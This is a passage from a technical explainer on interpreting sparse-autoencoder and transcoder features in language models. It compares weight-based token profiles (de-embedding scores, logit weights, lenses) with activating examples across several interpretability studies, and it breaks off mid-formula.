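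A feature's list of logit weights can be mostly noise. Researchers trained two transformers on the same data from different random starts, and both developed an Arabic feature. The two features' activations correlate at 0.91, but their logit weights correlate at only 0.23. The most extreme pair of matching features fires on "pone", an abbreviation for the journal *PLOS ONE* in citations, and predicts the full stop that comes next. Their activations correlate at 0.98, but their logit weights correlate negatively, because the full stop has a high weight in both models and every other token's weight is noise.

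Bricken and colleagues call this noise *interference*. It is hard to avoid because their model's residual stream has only 128 dimensions, so the typical cosine similarity between unrelated directions is about 0.09 in size, more than twice the figure for GPT-2 small. With thousands of features and a whole vocabulary of tokens in that space, most pairs of feature and token get a small weight that nobody should interpret. These weights do the model little harm because the tokens they affect are usually implausible anyway. When the team weighted each feature's activations by the logit weight of the token that came next, the matching features agreed well again. So even where the direct path is complete, only the few tokens whose weights stand out from the rest carry over from one model to another.

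On the input side, the equivalent case is an MLP that reads nothing except embeddings. In most transformers no MLP does, because attention runs first in every layer. Pythia is an exception: its attention and MLP run in parallel, so both read the stream as it was before the layer. As Dunefsky and colleagues point out, the first MLP then sees only the token embeddings. Pythia also has no position vectors in the stream, which leaves

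$$z(w) = \text{ReLU}\left(f_{\text{enc}} \cdot \text{LN}(e_w) + b\right)$$

as the activation of a first-layer transcoder feature on token $w$. We can compute the normalisation exactly as well, because it depends only on $e_w$. There are about 50,000 possible inputs, and the formula gives the feature's activation on each of them. Activating examples would add nothing here except how common each token is. But a feature with this input can't respond to context at all, so weights explain it completely only because there is so little to explain.

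GPT-2's first MLP runs after attention. Leaving out biases and the normalisation just before the MLP, a feature there receives

$$f_{\text{enc}} \cdot e_w + f_{\text{enc}} \cdot p_t + \sum_h \sum_{s \le t} A^h_{ts}\; f_{\text{enc}} \cdot W^h_{OV}\,\text{LN}(e_s + p_s),$$

where $A^h_{ts}$ is the weight that head $h$ at position $t$ places on position $s$. Most of the extra term is still fixed. For each of the 12 heads, we could compute a second list of scores showing which tokens would activate the feature if that head attended to them. Only the attention weights depend on the text. The Polish-surname feature belongs to this layer, so even its very readable list is incomplete in principle: a first name a few words earlier could affect it through a head.

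### Identifying features without seeing their text

Neither argument applies to features in the middle of a deep model, which Dunefsky and colleagues tested. They picked random features from the transcoder for layer 8 of GPT-2 small (the ninth of twelve layers, since numbering starts at zero) and tried to work out what each one fires on without seeing the tokens of any prompt. They referred to prompts and positions only by number. They could use anything computed from weights, including de-embedding scores, and could also run the model on the hidden prompts and use the resulting activations to see which earlier features had contributed.

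The main example is feature 355. The analysis starts with a prompt on which the feature fires strongly and traces the largest contributions to that activation back through the model.

Two first-layer features contributed strongly at the position where the feature fires. The tokens with the highest de-embedding scores for both were variants of the semicolon, so the hidden token was presumably a semicolon. A layer-6 feature also contributed at the same position. Its strongest links to the first layer, as measured by weights, included the same two semicolon features.

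The other contributions came from earlier positions through attention heads. One came from the position just before the semicolon, from a first-layer feature whose top tokens were years such as 1973 and 1971. Another came from a few positions further back, from a feature whose top token was an opening bracket. A layer-6 feature was active between the two, directly before the year. The researchers identified it from its strongest links to the first layer, which led to one feature for Eastern European surname endings and one for English surnames like "Hawkins" and "Robertson".

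Put together, the hidden text had an opening bracket, something unknown, a surname, a year and a semicolon. The researchers guessed that feature 355 fires on semicolons inside parenthetical citations, as in "(Smith 1998; Jones 2004)". They then looked at its activating examples and found that they had guessed correctly.

It would be hard to arrive at "semicolon in a citation" by luck, but this interpretation didn't come from weights alone. Finding prompts on which the feature fires requires running the model over a body of text, and the list of contributors comes from running it on one of those prompts. The weights supplied the meaning of each contributor, mostly through de-embedding scores for first-layer features, where the direct path is nearly complete. Neither feature 355 nor the layer-6 surname feature was identified from its own de-embedding scores.

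The rules also let a researcher more or less reconstruct the hidden text, because first-layer features often respond to a single token. Anyone who knows which of these features are active at a position can look up their de-embedding scores. Dunefsky and colleagues noticed this and ran a *restricted* version of the study, which forbids using first-layer activations on the hidden prompts. The researcher can still see which features in later layers contributed, but has to work out what they mean by following their weights down to the first layer and reading the de-embedding scores there. This version comes much closer to testing what a researcher can learn from weights, although it still depends on running prompts.

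The main text counts nine studies in one place and eight in another, with six of the eight under the restricted rules. The appendix lists nine, two under the original rules and seven under the restricted ones. Five of the nine succeeded, two mostly succeeded and two failed.

Five out of nine is 56%, but the sample is so small that the 95% confidence interval runs from about 21% to 86%. Counting the near misses as successes gives 78%, with an interval from about 40% to 97%. These results show that weights are of some use in the upper half of GPT-2 small, because hardly any wrong method would correctly describe five of nine random features. They don't show whether the method works for most features. It would also help to know how often people reading activating examples would have described the same nine features correctly. The same team's reading of examples from Pythia-410M doesn't answer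 this question, because spotting a pattern in visible text is easier than predicting it.

In these failures, a researcher who relied on weights alone would have had no activating examples to check the guess against, and a wrong guess can seem as coherent as a right one.

### An automatic version

More recently, *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) automates this kind of reasoning with a procedure called WeightLens. It describes transcoder features without using a text collection or having a second language model write the descriptions.

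For each feature, WeightLens keeps only the tokens whose de-embedding scores are far above the feature's average. The cut-off is 4 standard deviations in GPT-2 small and 4.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, which have larger vocabularies. It then looks for features in earlier layers whose decoder vectors match the feature's encoder vector unusually well, by more than 3 standard deviations, and adds the tokens already found for those features. Finally, it runs each candidate token through the model by itself and discards the tokens that don't activate the feature. A researcher can add the tokens with outlying logit weights to the description, but the procedure can't check them.

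The cut-offs fit what the one-layer model showed about interference. If a feature's scores followed a normal distribution, about one token in 32,000 would exceed 4 standard deviations, or between one and two tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary. A list of ten outliers is therefore probably not noise. The cut-off for links between features is much looser. One feature in 740 would pass it by chance, or about 33 of the 24,576 in each GPT-2 layer. A layer-8 feature, with eight layers below it, could pick up more than 250 accidental links. Without the last step, most of the borrowed tokens would be noise, which would carry into later layers.

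WeightLens needs no dataset, but that last step requires running the model, which means the method doesn't rely on weights alone. A run on one token goes through every attention head and MLP below the feature, so it tests all the indirect paths that the dot products leave out. Golimblevskaia and colleagues say they need this step because they found no principled way to separate real links from noise using only the weights.

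At least one token passed the check for 58.8% of features in GPT-2 small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. So for most features in the two newer models, the procedure produces no description of what activates them. The descriptions it does produce hold up fairly well. Golimblevskaia and colleagues compared them with descriptions written from activating examples, on about 250 features per layer of Gemma-2-2B. Text that another language model wrote from a WeightLens description usually activated the feature at least as well as text it wrote from an example-based description. The WeightLens descriptions did worse on *purity*, a measure of whether a feature fires only on what its description mentions, as one would expect from a method that can only find single words. The features that WeightLens couldn't describe also had poorer descriptions from examples, so many of them may just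 be hard to describe.

A layer-3 feature in Gemma-2-2B shows how a description can pass the check and still mislead. The feature fires on Python code that uses the plotting library matplotlib and on the word "receptor". WeightLens found "receptor" in the de-embedding scores, and the word activated the feature on its own. An earlier feature for "plots" and "plotted" is also strongly linked to this one, but those words don't activate it without context, so the procedure dropped them. The final description correctly included "receptor" but left out the plotting code.

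Two features for the word "all" in the same model test more directly whether a late feature's own token profile is enough. The layer-18 feature's de-embedding scores are easy to read, with "All", "all" and "ALL" near the top. The layer-20 feature also fires on forms of "all", but its highest-scoring tokens are "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", none of which activates it. Its weights do contain a usable clue, an extremely strong link to the layer-18 feature. When Golimblevskaia and colleagues ran the model on "The team completed all", this link contributed 8.03 to the layer-20 feature's activation. The embedding of "all" contributed slightly more, 8.91, although that figure includes routes through attention heads as well as the direct path. A researcher who looked only at the layer-20 feature's top de-embedding scores would have missed the contribution from "all".

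## The view that token profiles supplement activating examples

Anyone who had looked at text on which the layer-20 feature fires would have immediately noticed the word "all". Many researchers therefore start from activating examples, then use token profiles to refine or correct the description.

Their main reason is that features often respond to a token only in certain contexts, which a list of tokens can't express. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" when it follows "don't" or "won't". Suppose, using invented numbers, that the embedding of "stop" adds 1.0 to the feature's activation, an attention head that detects "don't" adds 0.8, and the bias is −1.5. "Stop" after "don't" then totals 0.3, so the feature fires. It doesn't fire on "stop" alone, which totals −0.5, or on a word that contributes nothing, such as "run", which totals −0.7 even after "don't". The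 de-embedding score contains only the 1.0, so a description based on it would wrongly predict that the feature fires on every "stop".

Some features don't depend on context. EleutherAI took GPT-2 features that fire mostly on twenty or fewer distinct tokens, placed each of those tokens among 19 random ones, and checked whether the features still fired. A substantial portion of them did in the earlier layers. A list of tokens may be enough to interpret those features, but the others need examples that show the surrounding text.

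Context matters less on the output side, because a feature's logit weights are the same wherever it fires.

### Adding promoted tokens to the examples

EleutherAI's pipeline has a language model, Llama-3 70B, describe a feature from passages with the activating tokens marked. Researchers can add the strength of each activation and a list of the tokens the feature promotes most. The list helped with a feature in a Pythia model that fires on prepositions, auxiliary verbs, punctuation and other tokens with nothing obvious in common. Llama found no pattern in the examples alone. When it also saw the promoted tokens, which were " her", " she", " herself" and their variants, it revised its description to mention female pronouns.

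Over many features, however, such extra information did not significantly improve scores. EleutherAI thinks the model focused on irrelevant details and wrote vaguer descriptions. Another probable reason is that both scores test how well a description predicts where a feature activates, and a correct statement about its outputs helps little with that. In *detection*, a second model reads a description and picks out the passages that activate the feature. In *fuzzing*, it judges whether the marks in a passage are on the right tokens. Someone who knows that a feature promotes "she" still can't pick out the function words it fires on, unless they can tell where Pythia would predict a female pronoun.

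Parkhamchuk and Payne ran into the same problem in a project from late 2025. They used EleutherAI's library Delphi to describe 50 features from layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, and found 19 of the descriptions inadequate. They note that Delphi doesn't examine promoted tokens, although EleutherAI had experimented with them in 2024. Seven of the inadequate descriptions covered input patterns although the feature seemed to be about predicting the next token. Feature 11, for example, predicts words related to applications. A human description that said this scored 55% on detection, while Delphi's description of the inputs scored 85.5%. They also built an automated agent that could look up promoted tokens and amplify features, but it rarely used these tools because the results didn't improve its scores.

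People who label features by hand often use Neuronpedia, a website that shows a feature's activating passages and promoted tokens on one page. Experts who worked this way for Parkhamchuk and Payne averaged 58% on detection over 27 features, compared with 85% for Delphi. The experts had instructions to cover edge cases and effects on the output, which seems to make a description harder for a scoring model to apply. These scores therefore make it difficult to tell whether the experts' descriptions were worse.

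### Separate tests for inputs and outputs

Gur-Arieh and colleagues avoid this problem by testing each description against both what activates the feature and what the feature does to the model's text. They compare three kinds of evidence, from which a language model (usually GPT-4o mini) writes descriptions.

*MaxAct*, the usual method, uses the passages that activate the feature most. *VocabProj* uses only weights, and takes the tokens with the 50 highest and 50 lowest logit weights. *TokenChange* runs the model on 32 random snippets of text, first normally and then with the feature held at a high value, and takes the 20 tokens with the highest average change in logit and the 20 with the lowest. Unlike VocabProj, it includes how later layers respond to the feature.

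For the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro reads a feature's description and writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. The researchers record the feature's highest activation in each sentence, and the description passes if the average is higher for the first five. If the feature stays off in all ten sentences, the description fails, so a poor method can score far below 50%.

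For the output test, the model continues three short openings such as "I think" while the researchers hold the feature at four values. They do the same with two random features. They then ask GPT-4o mini to pick which of the three sets of texts matches the feature's description. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

The study covers 4,160 SAE features from Gemma-2 2B, 2,560 from Llama-3.1 8B and 2,880 from GPT-2 small, and 2,560 ordinary MLP neurons from the instruction-tuned Llama. The table gives the percentage of descriptions that passed each test (input / output) for four of the SAE sets, with margins of error of about 2 to 3 points. In the rows that combine methods, GPT-4o mini received all the evidence at once, except in the last row, which joins three finished descriptions.

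| Evidence | Gemma-2, residual stream | Gemma-2, MLP | Llama-3.1, residual stream | GPT-2, residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxAct | 56.6 / 49.2 | 50.4 / 35.1 | 30.3 / 71.8 | 44.4 / 44.1 |
| VocabProj | 50.1 / 56.5 | 20.9 / 37.2 | 18.2 / 64.2 | 23.7 / 42.8 |
| TokenChange | 44.7 / 54.9 | 22.3 / 40.3 | 21.4 / 72.0 | 25.4 / 43.4 |
| MaxAct + VocabProj | 66.9 / 52.0 | 56.6 / 38.6 | 36.9 / 68.9 | 59.6 / 47.2 |
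| VocabProj + TokenChange | 53.1 / 63.0 | 24.3 / 46.6 | 20.9 / 67.4 | 29.2 / 44.2 |
| All three | 66.6 / 64.9 | 55.7 / 48.7 | 36.0 / 71.2 | 60.4 / 47.2 |
| All three, joined | 57.7 / 66.9 | 31.6 / 49.9 | 28.5 / 75.4 | 42.4 / 46.9 |

Activating examples are the best single source on the input test in every column. VocabProj comes within 7 points of them in Gemma-2's residual stream but trails by 12 to 30 points elsewhere. Gemma-2 may suit VocabProj because the model ties its embeddings and its SAEs have similar encoder and decoder vectors, so a feature tends to promote the tokens that activate it. But GPT-2 also ties its embeddings, and VocabProj does much worse there.

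Gur-Arieh and colleagues conclude that the two output-based methods beat MaxAct on the output test for all models and feature types, but their results are less uniform. VocabProj leads MaxAct by 7 points in Gemma-2's residual stream and by 9 for the Llama neurons, but trails it by nearly 8 in Llama's residual stream. The other differences in the table are within the margin of error. So a list of promoted tokens is not reliably a better guide to a feature's effects than a summary of its activating examples.

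The most relevant comparison for this view is MaxAct alone against MaxAct with VocabProj. Adding the promoted tokens raises the input score by 6 to 15 points in every column, while the output score changes by −3 to +4. This is odd, since the added tokens describe outputs. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that a longer description gives Gemini more words to put in its sentences, and only one of them has to activate the feature. Longer descriptions have no such advantage in EleutherAI's detection task, which may be why the same addition didn't help there.

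Running the model produces larger gains on the output test. In Gemma-2's residual stream, examples combined with TokenChange score 61.9, about 10 points more than examples combined with VocabProj.

Six graduate students also rated descriptions of 100 Gemma-2 features. They preferred MaxAct for inputs, VocabProj for outputs and the combination for both, although VocabProj's lead on outputs was smaller than the researchers had expected. Someone with millions of features to label may care more about saving computation than about a few points. Gur-Arieh and colleagues estimate that describing all the MLP neurons in Gemma-2 2B takes about 140 times as much computation with MaxAct as with VocabProj, even with a small sample of text.

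### Why the study left out de-embedding scores

To choose the vectors for VocabProj, Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried all four pairings of encoder or decoder with embedding or unembedding, and scored the resulting descriptions on the input test. They kept the decoder with the unembedding because its descriptions passed for 44% of features in Gemma-2, 27% in Llama and 29% in GPT-2. The encoder with the embedding passed for only 29%, 16% and 21%, even though that pairing measures which tokens activate a feature.

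The trial was too small to settle much. It used 52 features from Gemma-2, 64 from Llama and 24 from GPT-2, and the confidence intervals for these two pairings overlap in all three models. The Gemma-2 scores also suggest that the results were noisy. Gemma-2 ties its embeddings, so pairing the decoder with the embedding or the unembedding uses the same matrix, and the two lists can differ only through the final normalisation. Yet the embedding version scored 52% and the unembedding version 44%, and in a second trial with 260 features the order reversed, to 37% and 41%.

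De-embedding scores also mean different things for different features in the sample. The sample covered all layers, and some of the SAEs reconstruct the output of an MLP, so their encoders don't take an embedding as input. Liu and Deng kept the encoder pairing in their own work because, in Llama, it reveals early token-specific features that a list of promoted tokens misses.

### Inputs for features thought dead

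Token profiles are most useful as a supplement when there are no activating examples. In some of Gemma-2's SAEs, up to 29% of features never fired on the text that Neuronpedia uses. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried to activate 1,850 of these features. For each one, Gemini wrote 150 sentences based on the VocabProj and TokenChange descriptions, and they built another 1,450 prompts by randomly combining tokens from the two lists.

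Of the residual-stream features, 491 (reported as 62%) activated on at least one prompt, as did 85 of the MLP features (9.1%). A layer-23 feature that promotes tokens about games and players fired on a line about "player agency" and "branching narratives". When the researchers amplified this feature, the model wrote about games.

That example is unusually neat. Only 12% of the revived features fired on one of Gemini's sentences, while 73% fired on a prompt of only the start-of-text marker and a single token. A comparison with random tokens would help, because with 1,600 attempts per feature, some might have fired on almost any varied set of prompts. A lone token at the start of a text is also an unusual input for a model. Still, the researchers now have activating inputs for features that previously had none.

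### When the profile and the examples disagree

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared MaxAct and VocabProj descriptions by hand for 100 SAE features from Gemma-2. The two descriptions were similar for 41% of features. For another 23% they covered different aspects that made sense together, and for 23% the promoted tokens expressed a broader concept than the examples. For the remaining 13%, the descriptions had no clear relation. The comparison included only descriptions that had passed both tests, so agreement among all features is probably lower. Sorting features into these groups also takes judgement. One feature in the "broader" group has examples about bird species and wildlife, but its promoted tokens are about birdwatching, arguably a narrower topic.

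When two descriptions of a feature disagree, both can be right. Feature 5635 in layer 19 of Gemma-2 2B fires on "Inauguration", "Election" and "funeral", and promotes "week", "day" and "year". *Enhancing Automated Interpretability Pipelines with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, a blog version of the study, explains that the feature helps produce phrases like "election year" and "inauguration day". One can check each description separately. New sentences about events should activate the feature, and amplifying it should make words for periods of time more likely. If both checks succeed, the feature's description should include both the events and the periods of time.

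Other features look incoherent as lists of tokens because they depend on context. Parkhamchuk and Payne describe one that fires on "so" and "thus" in "so far" and "thus far", and on "to" in "to date". The connection is hard to guess from those tokens alone. The activating examples make it obvious, but they can also mislead, because the model reads from left to right and hasn't processed "far" when the feature fires on "so". The feature must be responding to earlier words that make "far" likely, and it probably promotes "far" and "date". A researcher can detect this kind of dependence by running the token by itself or among random tokens, as EleutherAI did, and then restoring the original context.

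A token with a high de-embedding score may also fail to activate a feature because of the bias, as " Smith" does in the three-dimensional example. In a real model, an intermediate layer might instead have cancelled the token's contribution. The score alone isn't enough to tell which of these keeps "Penh" from activating the layer-20 "all" feature, but one can check by running the model on the token and computing $f_{\text{enc}} \cdot x$ before adding the bias. If the result is still close to the de-embedding score, the bias is keeping the feature off. If it's much lower, intermediate layers have reduced the token's contribution.

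The Llama and GPT-2 SAEs in Gur-Arieh and colleagues' study keep only a fixed number of the strongest activations for each input. A feature can therefore overcome its bias and still be set to zero because enough other features are stronger.

Sometimes a feature doesn't fire on a token it should represent because a more specific feature does so. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, call this *feature absorption*. In an SAE on layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B, they found a feature that fires on most tokens beginning with S but not on " short", where a feature for variants of "short" fires instead. They trained a simple classifier on the model's activations to find the direction that represents "starts with S". The "short" feature's decoder vector has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with this direction, about a fifth of the S feature's. But the "short" feature fires about five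 times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of the direction.

Chanin and colleagues then asked the model for the first letter of " short" and set features to zero one at a time. Zeroing the "short" feature hurt the model's answer far more than zeroing any other. The effect disappeared when they removed the S direction from the feature's decoder vector before zeroing it, so the model's answer depended on that component.

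The sparsity penalty explains why SAEs learn this. Let $a$ and $b$ be perpendicular unit vectors for "starts with S" and "short". On " short", the SAE has to reconstruct $a + b$. With one feature for each vector, it needs two activations of 1, for a total of 2. If the "short" feature instead writes along $(a + b)/\sqrt{2}$, a single activation of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ reconstructs the same vector with a lower penalty. The S feature then has to stay off on " short", which its encoder can do by reading along $a - b$. This gives 1 on other S-words and 0 on " short".

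Chanin and colleagues observed this pattern when they trained an SAE on artificial data with four known features, one of which occurred only together with another. The general feature's decoder vector was still correct, and only its encoder had the gap. So in a real SAE, neither the S feature's promoted tokens nor its top activating examples would show that " short" is missing. De-embedding scores might, at least in early layers, because an encoder that reads along $a - b$ gives " short" a lower score than other S-words. A more direct check is to run the model on many tokens that fit the description, look for other features that fire where the expected one doesn't, and remove them. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, so a description like "starts with S" probably has exceptions even when all the evidence supports it.

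Finally, the profile may be mostly noise, as it was for the "pone" feature, where only the full stop mattered. An automatic pipeline can easily hide this. The prompt for VocabProj tells GPT-4o mini to disregard unrelated tokens and name a common theme, and doesn't give it the option of answering that there is none. Screening the lists first would help. Liu and Deng built a simple classifier that uses token scores and similarities to decide whether a list is coherent, and compared it with the judgements of Llama-3-70B. Agreement averaged 0.83 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The classifier checks whether the tokens belong together, not whether they fit the activating examples.

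TokenChange is another check, because a token that ranks high by accident is less likely to gain probability when the feature is amplified. Feature 1450 in layer 19 of Gemma-2 2B is one of the features whose two descriptions had no clear relation. The examples suggest notable places, organisations and events, while VocabProj produced "self-reflection, purpose, and generalization". The TokenChange description mentions variations of the word "general". So the profile probably contains one real group of related tokens, and GPT-4o mini may have made up some of the rest of the theme.

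## The view that direct links leave out too much

A list of tokens that looks like noise may accurately describe a minor part of what a feature does. For one feature in the last layer of GPT-2 small, the tokens with the highest de-embedding scores include "stuff", "grain", "issance" and "banks", which have no clear theme in common. *Query Lens* traces the same encoder vector back through the earlier layers and gets "Food", "grocery", "famine" and "culinary". The researchers think many sparse features seem unreadable partly because the usual method looks only at the direct path. They call what travels along that path the *direct effect* and what passes through other attention and MLP layers the *indirect effect*.

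### How much the two scores omit

A layer-8 transcoder feature in GPT-2 small reads the residual stream after nine attention layers of 12 heads each and eight MLPs have written to it. Leaving biases aside, the stream is then a sum of 118 vectors: the token embedding, the position vector, 108 head outputs and 8 MLP outputs. The de-embedding score covers only the token embedding. The heads supply context, such as the "don't" before "stop", and the MLPs rewrite the token's own vector. If the feature responds to what an MLP added at "all" but not to the embedding of "all", the token gets a low score even though it reliably activates the feature.

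On the output side, the logit weight leaves out a feature's effects through later layers. Those layers take the feature's output as part of their input and add their own contributions to the logits, both at the same position and, through attention, at later ones. A feature may work mainly by changing where later heads attend.

*Query Lens* writes out all the routes from a feature in layer $l$ to the final residual vector as a product:

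$$\prod_{k>l} \left(I + J^k_{\text{MLP}}\right)\left(I + J^k_{\text{attn}}\right).$$

Each $J$ is a *Jacobian*, a matrix that gives the change in a module's output for a small change in its input. The identity matrix $I$ stands for skipping the module. Multiplying out the brackets gives one term for every way of choosing $I$ or $J$ from each bracket, so a feature with $n$ layers above it has $2^{2n}$ paths to the output, only one of which is direct. That is 64 paths with three layers above, about 4.2 million with eleven (as for an SAE feature after the first layer of GPT-2 small), and about 69 billion with eighteen.

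A path through many modules may carry almost nothing, so the number of paths alone doesn't show that the direct path is unimportant. Suppose each of the 22 modules above that GPT-2 feature responded with 5% of its input, always in the same direction. The total effect would be $1.05^{22} \approx 2.9$ times the direct effect, so indirect paths would carry about two thirds of the total. More than half of the indirect part would come from the 22 paths that use a single module. Real modules respond in different directions, so their contributions can cancel each other or the direct effect.

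### When a promoted token becomes less likely

The three-dimensional feature from earlier has a logit weight of 2.3 on " said", so at activation 3 it directly adds 6.9 to that token's logit. Now add a transcoder feature in a later layer. The dot product of the first feature's decoder vector with the later feature's encoder vector is 0.8, and the later feature has a logit weight of −4 on " said". The first feature raises the later one's activation by $3 \times 0.8 = 2.4$, which changes the logit by $2.4 \times (-4) = -9.6$. The total is

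$$6.9 - 9.6 = -2.7.$$

The token " said" is at the top of the feature's own profile, yet the feature lowers that token's logit. If the later feature doesn't write to " Poland", the logit of " Poland" still rises by 2.4, and the odds of " said" over " Poland" fall by a factor of $e^{5.1}$, or about 160. The direct path alone would have raised those odds by a factor of 90.

This calculation ignores normalisation and assumes that nothing else responds. It also assumes that the later feature is already active, so its ReLU passes on the whole 2.4. If the rest of the stream instead leaves the later feature 1.0 short of its threshold, its activation rises only to 1.4, which lowers the logit by 5.6 and makes the total effect +1.3. If the later feature starts 2.4 or more below its threshold, it stays off and the full +6.9 remains. The total changes sign when the later feature starts about 0.7 below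 its threshold. A researcher could therefore know all three weights exactly and still not know whether the earlier feature promotes " said" in a given sentence.

### Pulling the encoder vector back through a head

One remedy on the input side is to compute token scores for the indirect paths as well. If a head places weight $A_{ts}$ on position $s$, its contribution to a feature at position $t$ is

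$$A_{ts}\; f_{\text{enc}} \cdot W_{OV}\,x_s \;=\; A_{ts}\left(W_{OV}^\top f_{\text{enc}}\right) \cdot x_s.$$

Dunefsky and colleagues treat $p = W_{OV}^\top f_{\text{enc}}$ as a new feature vector. Its de-embedding scores, $W_E^\top p$, give a token list for a head in any layer below the feature, like the per-head lists for GPT-2's first MLP. These lists don't depend on the input and require one more matrix product per head.

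A layer-8 feature has a separate list of token scores for each of the 108 heads below it, plus 5,184 more for routes through two heads in different layers. The attention weights determine which lists matter. A token with a score of 5 contributes 4.5 if the head gives it a weight of 0.9, but only 0.05 if the weight is 0.01. Dunefsky and colleagues take the weights from a particular prompt, treat them as fixed, and acknowledge that their method doesn't explain how the model computes them.

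Dunefsky and colleagues' main demonstration uses the *greater-than circuit*, the part of GPT-2 small that completes "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a number above 37. Hanna and colleagues had found in 2023 that the layer-10 MLP is important in this circuit, so Dunefsky and colleagues studied that MLP's transcoder. The direct path can't explain this behaviour on the input side, because the number that matters is several positions back. When the model predicts the end year, the current token is always "17", so a feature's de-embedding score is the same whatever the start year.

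The team ran the model on all 100 prompts of this form and picked the layer-10 features whose activations varied most. On these prompts, first-layer features whose top tokens were two-digit numbers contributed strongly to the layer-10 features through head 1 of layer 9. The team then used weights alone to look for the strongest links through the same head. Two-digit numbers again appeared among the top tokens, although they make up only 100 of the more than 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary.

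To score each number $w$ for a layer-10 feature $j$, Dunefsky and colleagues combined the links with de-embedding scores:

$$S_j(w) = \sum_{i} \left(f^{(0)}_{\text{dec},i} \cdot W_{OV}^\top f^{(10)}_{\text{enc},j}\right)\left(f^{(0)}_{\text{enc},i} \cdot e_w\right).$$

The sum runs over the ten first-layer features with the strongest links. The first bracket is the link through the head, and the second is the first-layer feature's de-embedding score for $w$. The sum leaves out the first-layer biases and ReLUs, so a token can add to it through a feature the token would never activate. The scores still make sense for the three features that varied most. They are highest for start years where the feature raises the logits of later years and lowers those of earlier ones, which is what the task requires.

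They also tested how few of these features the model needs. They set all but the $k$ most variable transcoder features to zero, did the same with the MLP's neurons, and measured the probability of later years minus that of the start year and earlier ones. The transcoder did better than the neurons for $k$ below 24. At $k = 24$ its performance dropped sharply, because the 24th feature, number 5315, made the predictions worse.

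Feature 5315 directly raises the logits of all two-digit numbers by similar amounts, and Dunefsky and colleagues suggest that this similarity might explain the harm. But their measure applies the softmax only to two-digit numbers, so an exactly equal boost would cancel out. The harm must come from the differences between the boosts, from normalisation (a longer residual vector shrinks the gaps between logits), or from layer 11's response to the feature. The logit weights would show only the first of these.

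The greater-than circuit is a favourable case, since earlier work had already identified the relevant parts of the model. In the blind studies of random layer-8 features, pull-backs helped the researchers interpret one that fires on phrases like "said in an interview". On all three prompts they tried, the path through one layer-2 head led to a first-layer feature for "In". The path through a layer-4 head led to features for words like "allegedly" and "reportedly". For another layer-8 feature, the pull-backs gave "havoc", "amounts" and "massive" on one prompt and "airport", "total" and "resulted" on another. The researchers guessed that this feature fires on phrases like "with a total estimated". Their guess fitted many of the strongest examples but few of the weaker ones. They say pull-backs through attention tended to be harder to interpret.

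Paths through MLPs have a further problem, because transcoders only approximate the MLPs. One layer-8 feature fires on "caught" as a participle. Its activation is 19.97 on "He was caught" and 0.81 on "He caught the ball". With all the earlier MLPs replaced by their transcoders, the activations were 16.45 and 9.00. Most of the contrast between the two uses disappeared, so tracing weights through the transcoders would not fully explain it.

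### An effective embedding

Some of what the de-embedding score misses hardly depends on context. The first MLP transforms every token's embedding, and later layers can read the result. A researcher can compute this once for the whole vocabulary and replace each embedding with an *effective embedding*,

$$\tilde{e}_w = e_w + \text{MLP}_0\left(\text{LN}(e_w)\right),$$

then score tokens by $f_{\text{enc}} \cdot \tilde{e}_w$. The cost is one run of one MLP for each token in the vocabulary.

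One of the blind studies suggests why an effective embedding might help. Dunefsky and colleagues examined a layer-8 feature that turned out to fire on "All". The largest contribution to it, 3.5, came from a layer-7 feature at the same position, while the largest from any earlier position was 0.23. The layer-7 feature's strongest link to the first layer was to a feature whose top token was "All". So the information about the token came largely through MLPs, and little came from context. An effective embedding would include the first step of that route but not what the MLPs in between add.

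In Pythia, whose first MLP receives only the token embedding, the formula is exact and fully input-invariant. In GPT-2, it leaves out what position and the first attention layer add to the MLP's input. A researcher could instead run the model on each token by itself, as WeightLens does to check its candidates. This includes the effect of every MLP below the feature. Both methods give a token the same score in every prompt, but they leave out the effect of the surrounding text.

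### Fitted maps from a middle layer to the output

On the output side, a researcher can fit a matrix that stands in for all the later layers. The *tuned lens*, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns such a map for each layer. As Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, describe it, the lens changes a residual vector $x$ at layer $\ell$ to

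$$x' = x + W_\ell\, x + b_\ell.$$

Training adjusts $W_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ until unembedding $x'$ gives nearly the same token probabilities as the full model. The idea is that a middle layer may represent a concept along a different direction from the one the unembedding reads.

A mismatch of directions seems to be only part of the problem, though. Lawson and colleagues trained a single SAE on activations from all layers. They expected a feature that was active on a token to stay active over several layers, but it was often active at just one. Translating the activations with tuned lenses should have fixed this if the layers had merely represented the same content along different directions, but the results on small Pythia models were much the same.

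*Query Lens* tests the tuned lens on individual features by applying the map to the decoder vector before the unembedding. The resulting profiles predicted which tokens a feature promotes no better than ordinary logit weights did, although the same lenses had brought whole residual vectors much closer to the model's final output. *Query Lens* attributes this to the lens having learned from sums of many active features, which look quite different from a single decoder vector. The bias $b_\ell$ probably contributes too, because it adds the same list of token scores to every feature's profile. This matters more when the decoder vector is short.

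A map can also predict the final output without identifying what causes it. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) reports the criticism that on prompts with unstated intermediate steps, the tuned lens tends to skip to the final answer. Applied to a feature, such a map could list tokens that usually follow the feature in text but that the feature does nothing to promote. These maps can be large, too. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) puts a full set of lenses for the 405-billion-parameter Llama-3 at more than 200 billion parameters, and offers smaller, low-rank maps instead.

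The *Jacobian lens*, from Gurnee and colleagues in 2026, uses derivatives instead of a learned predictor. *Silent Alarm* (2026) gives the matrix for layer $\ell$ as

$$J_\ell = \text{mean}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],$$

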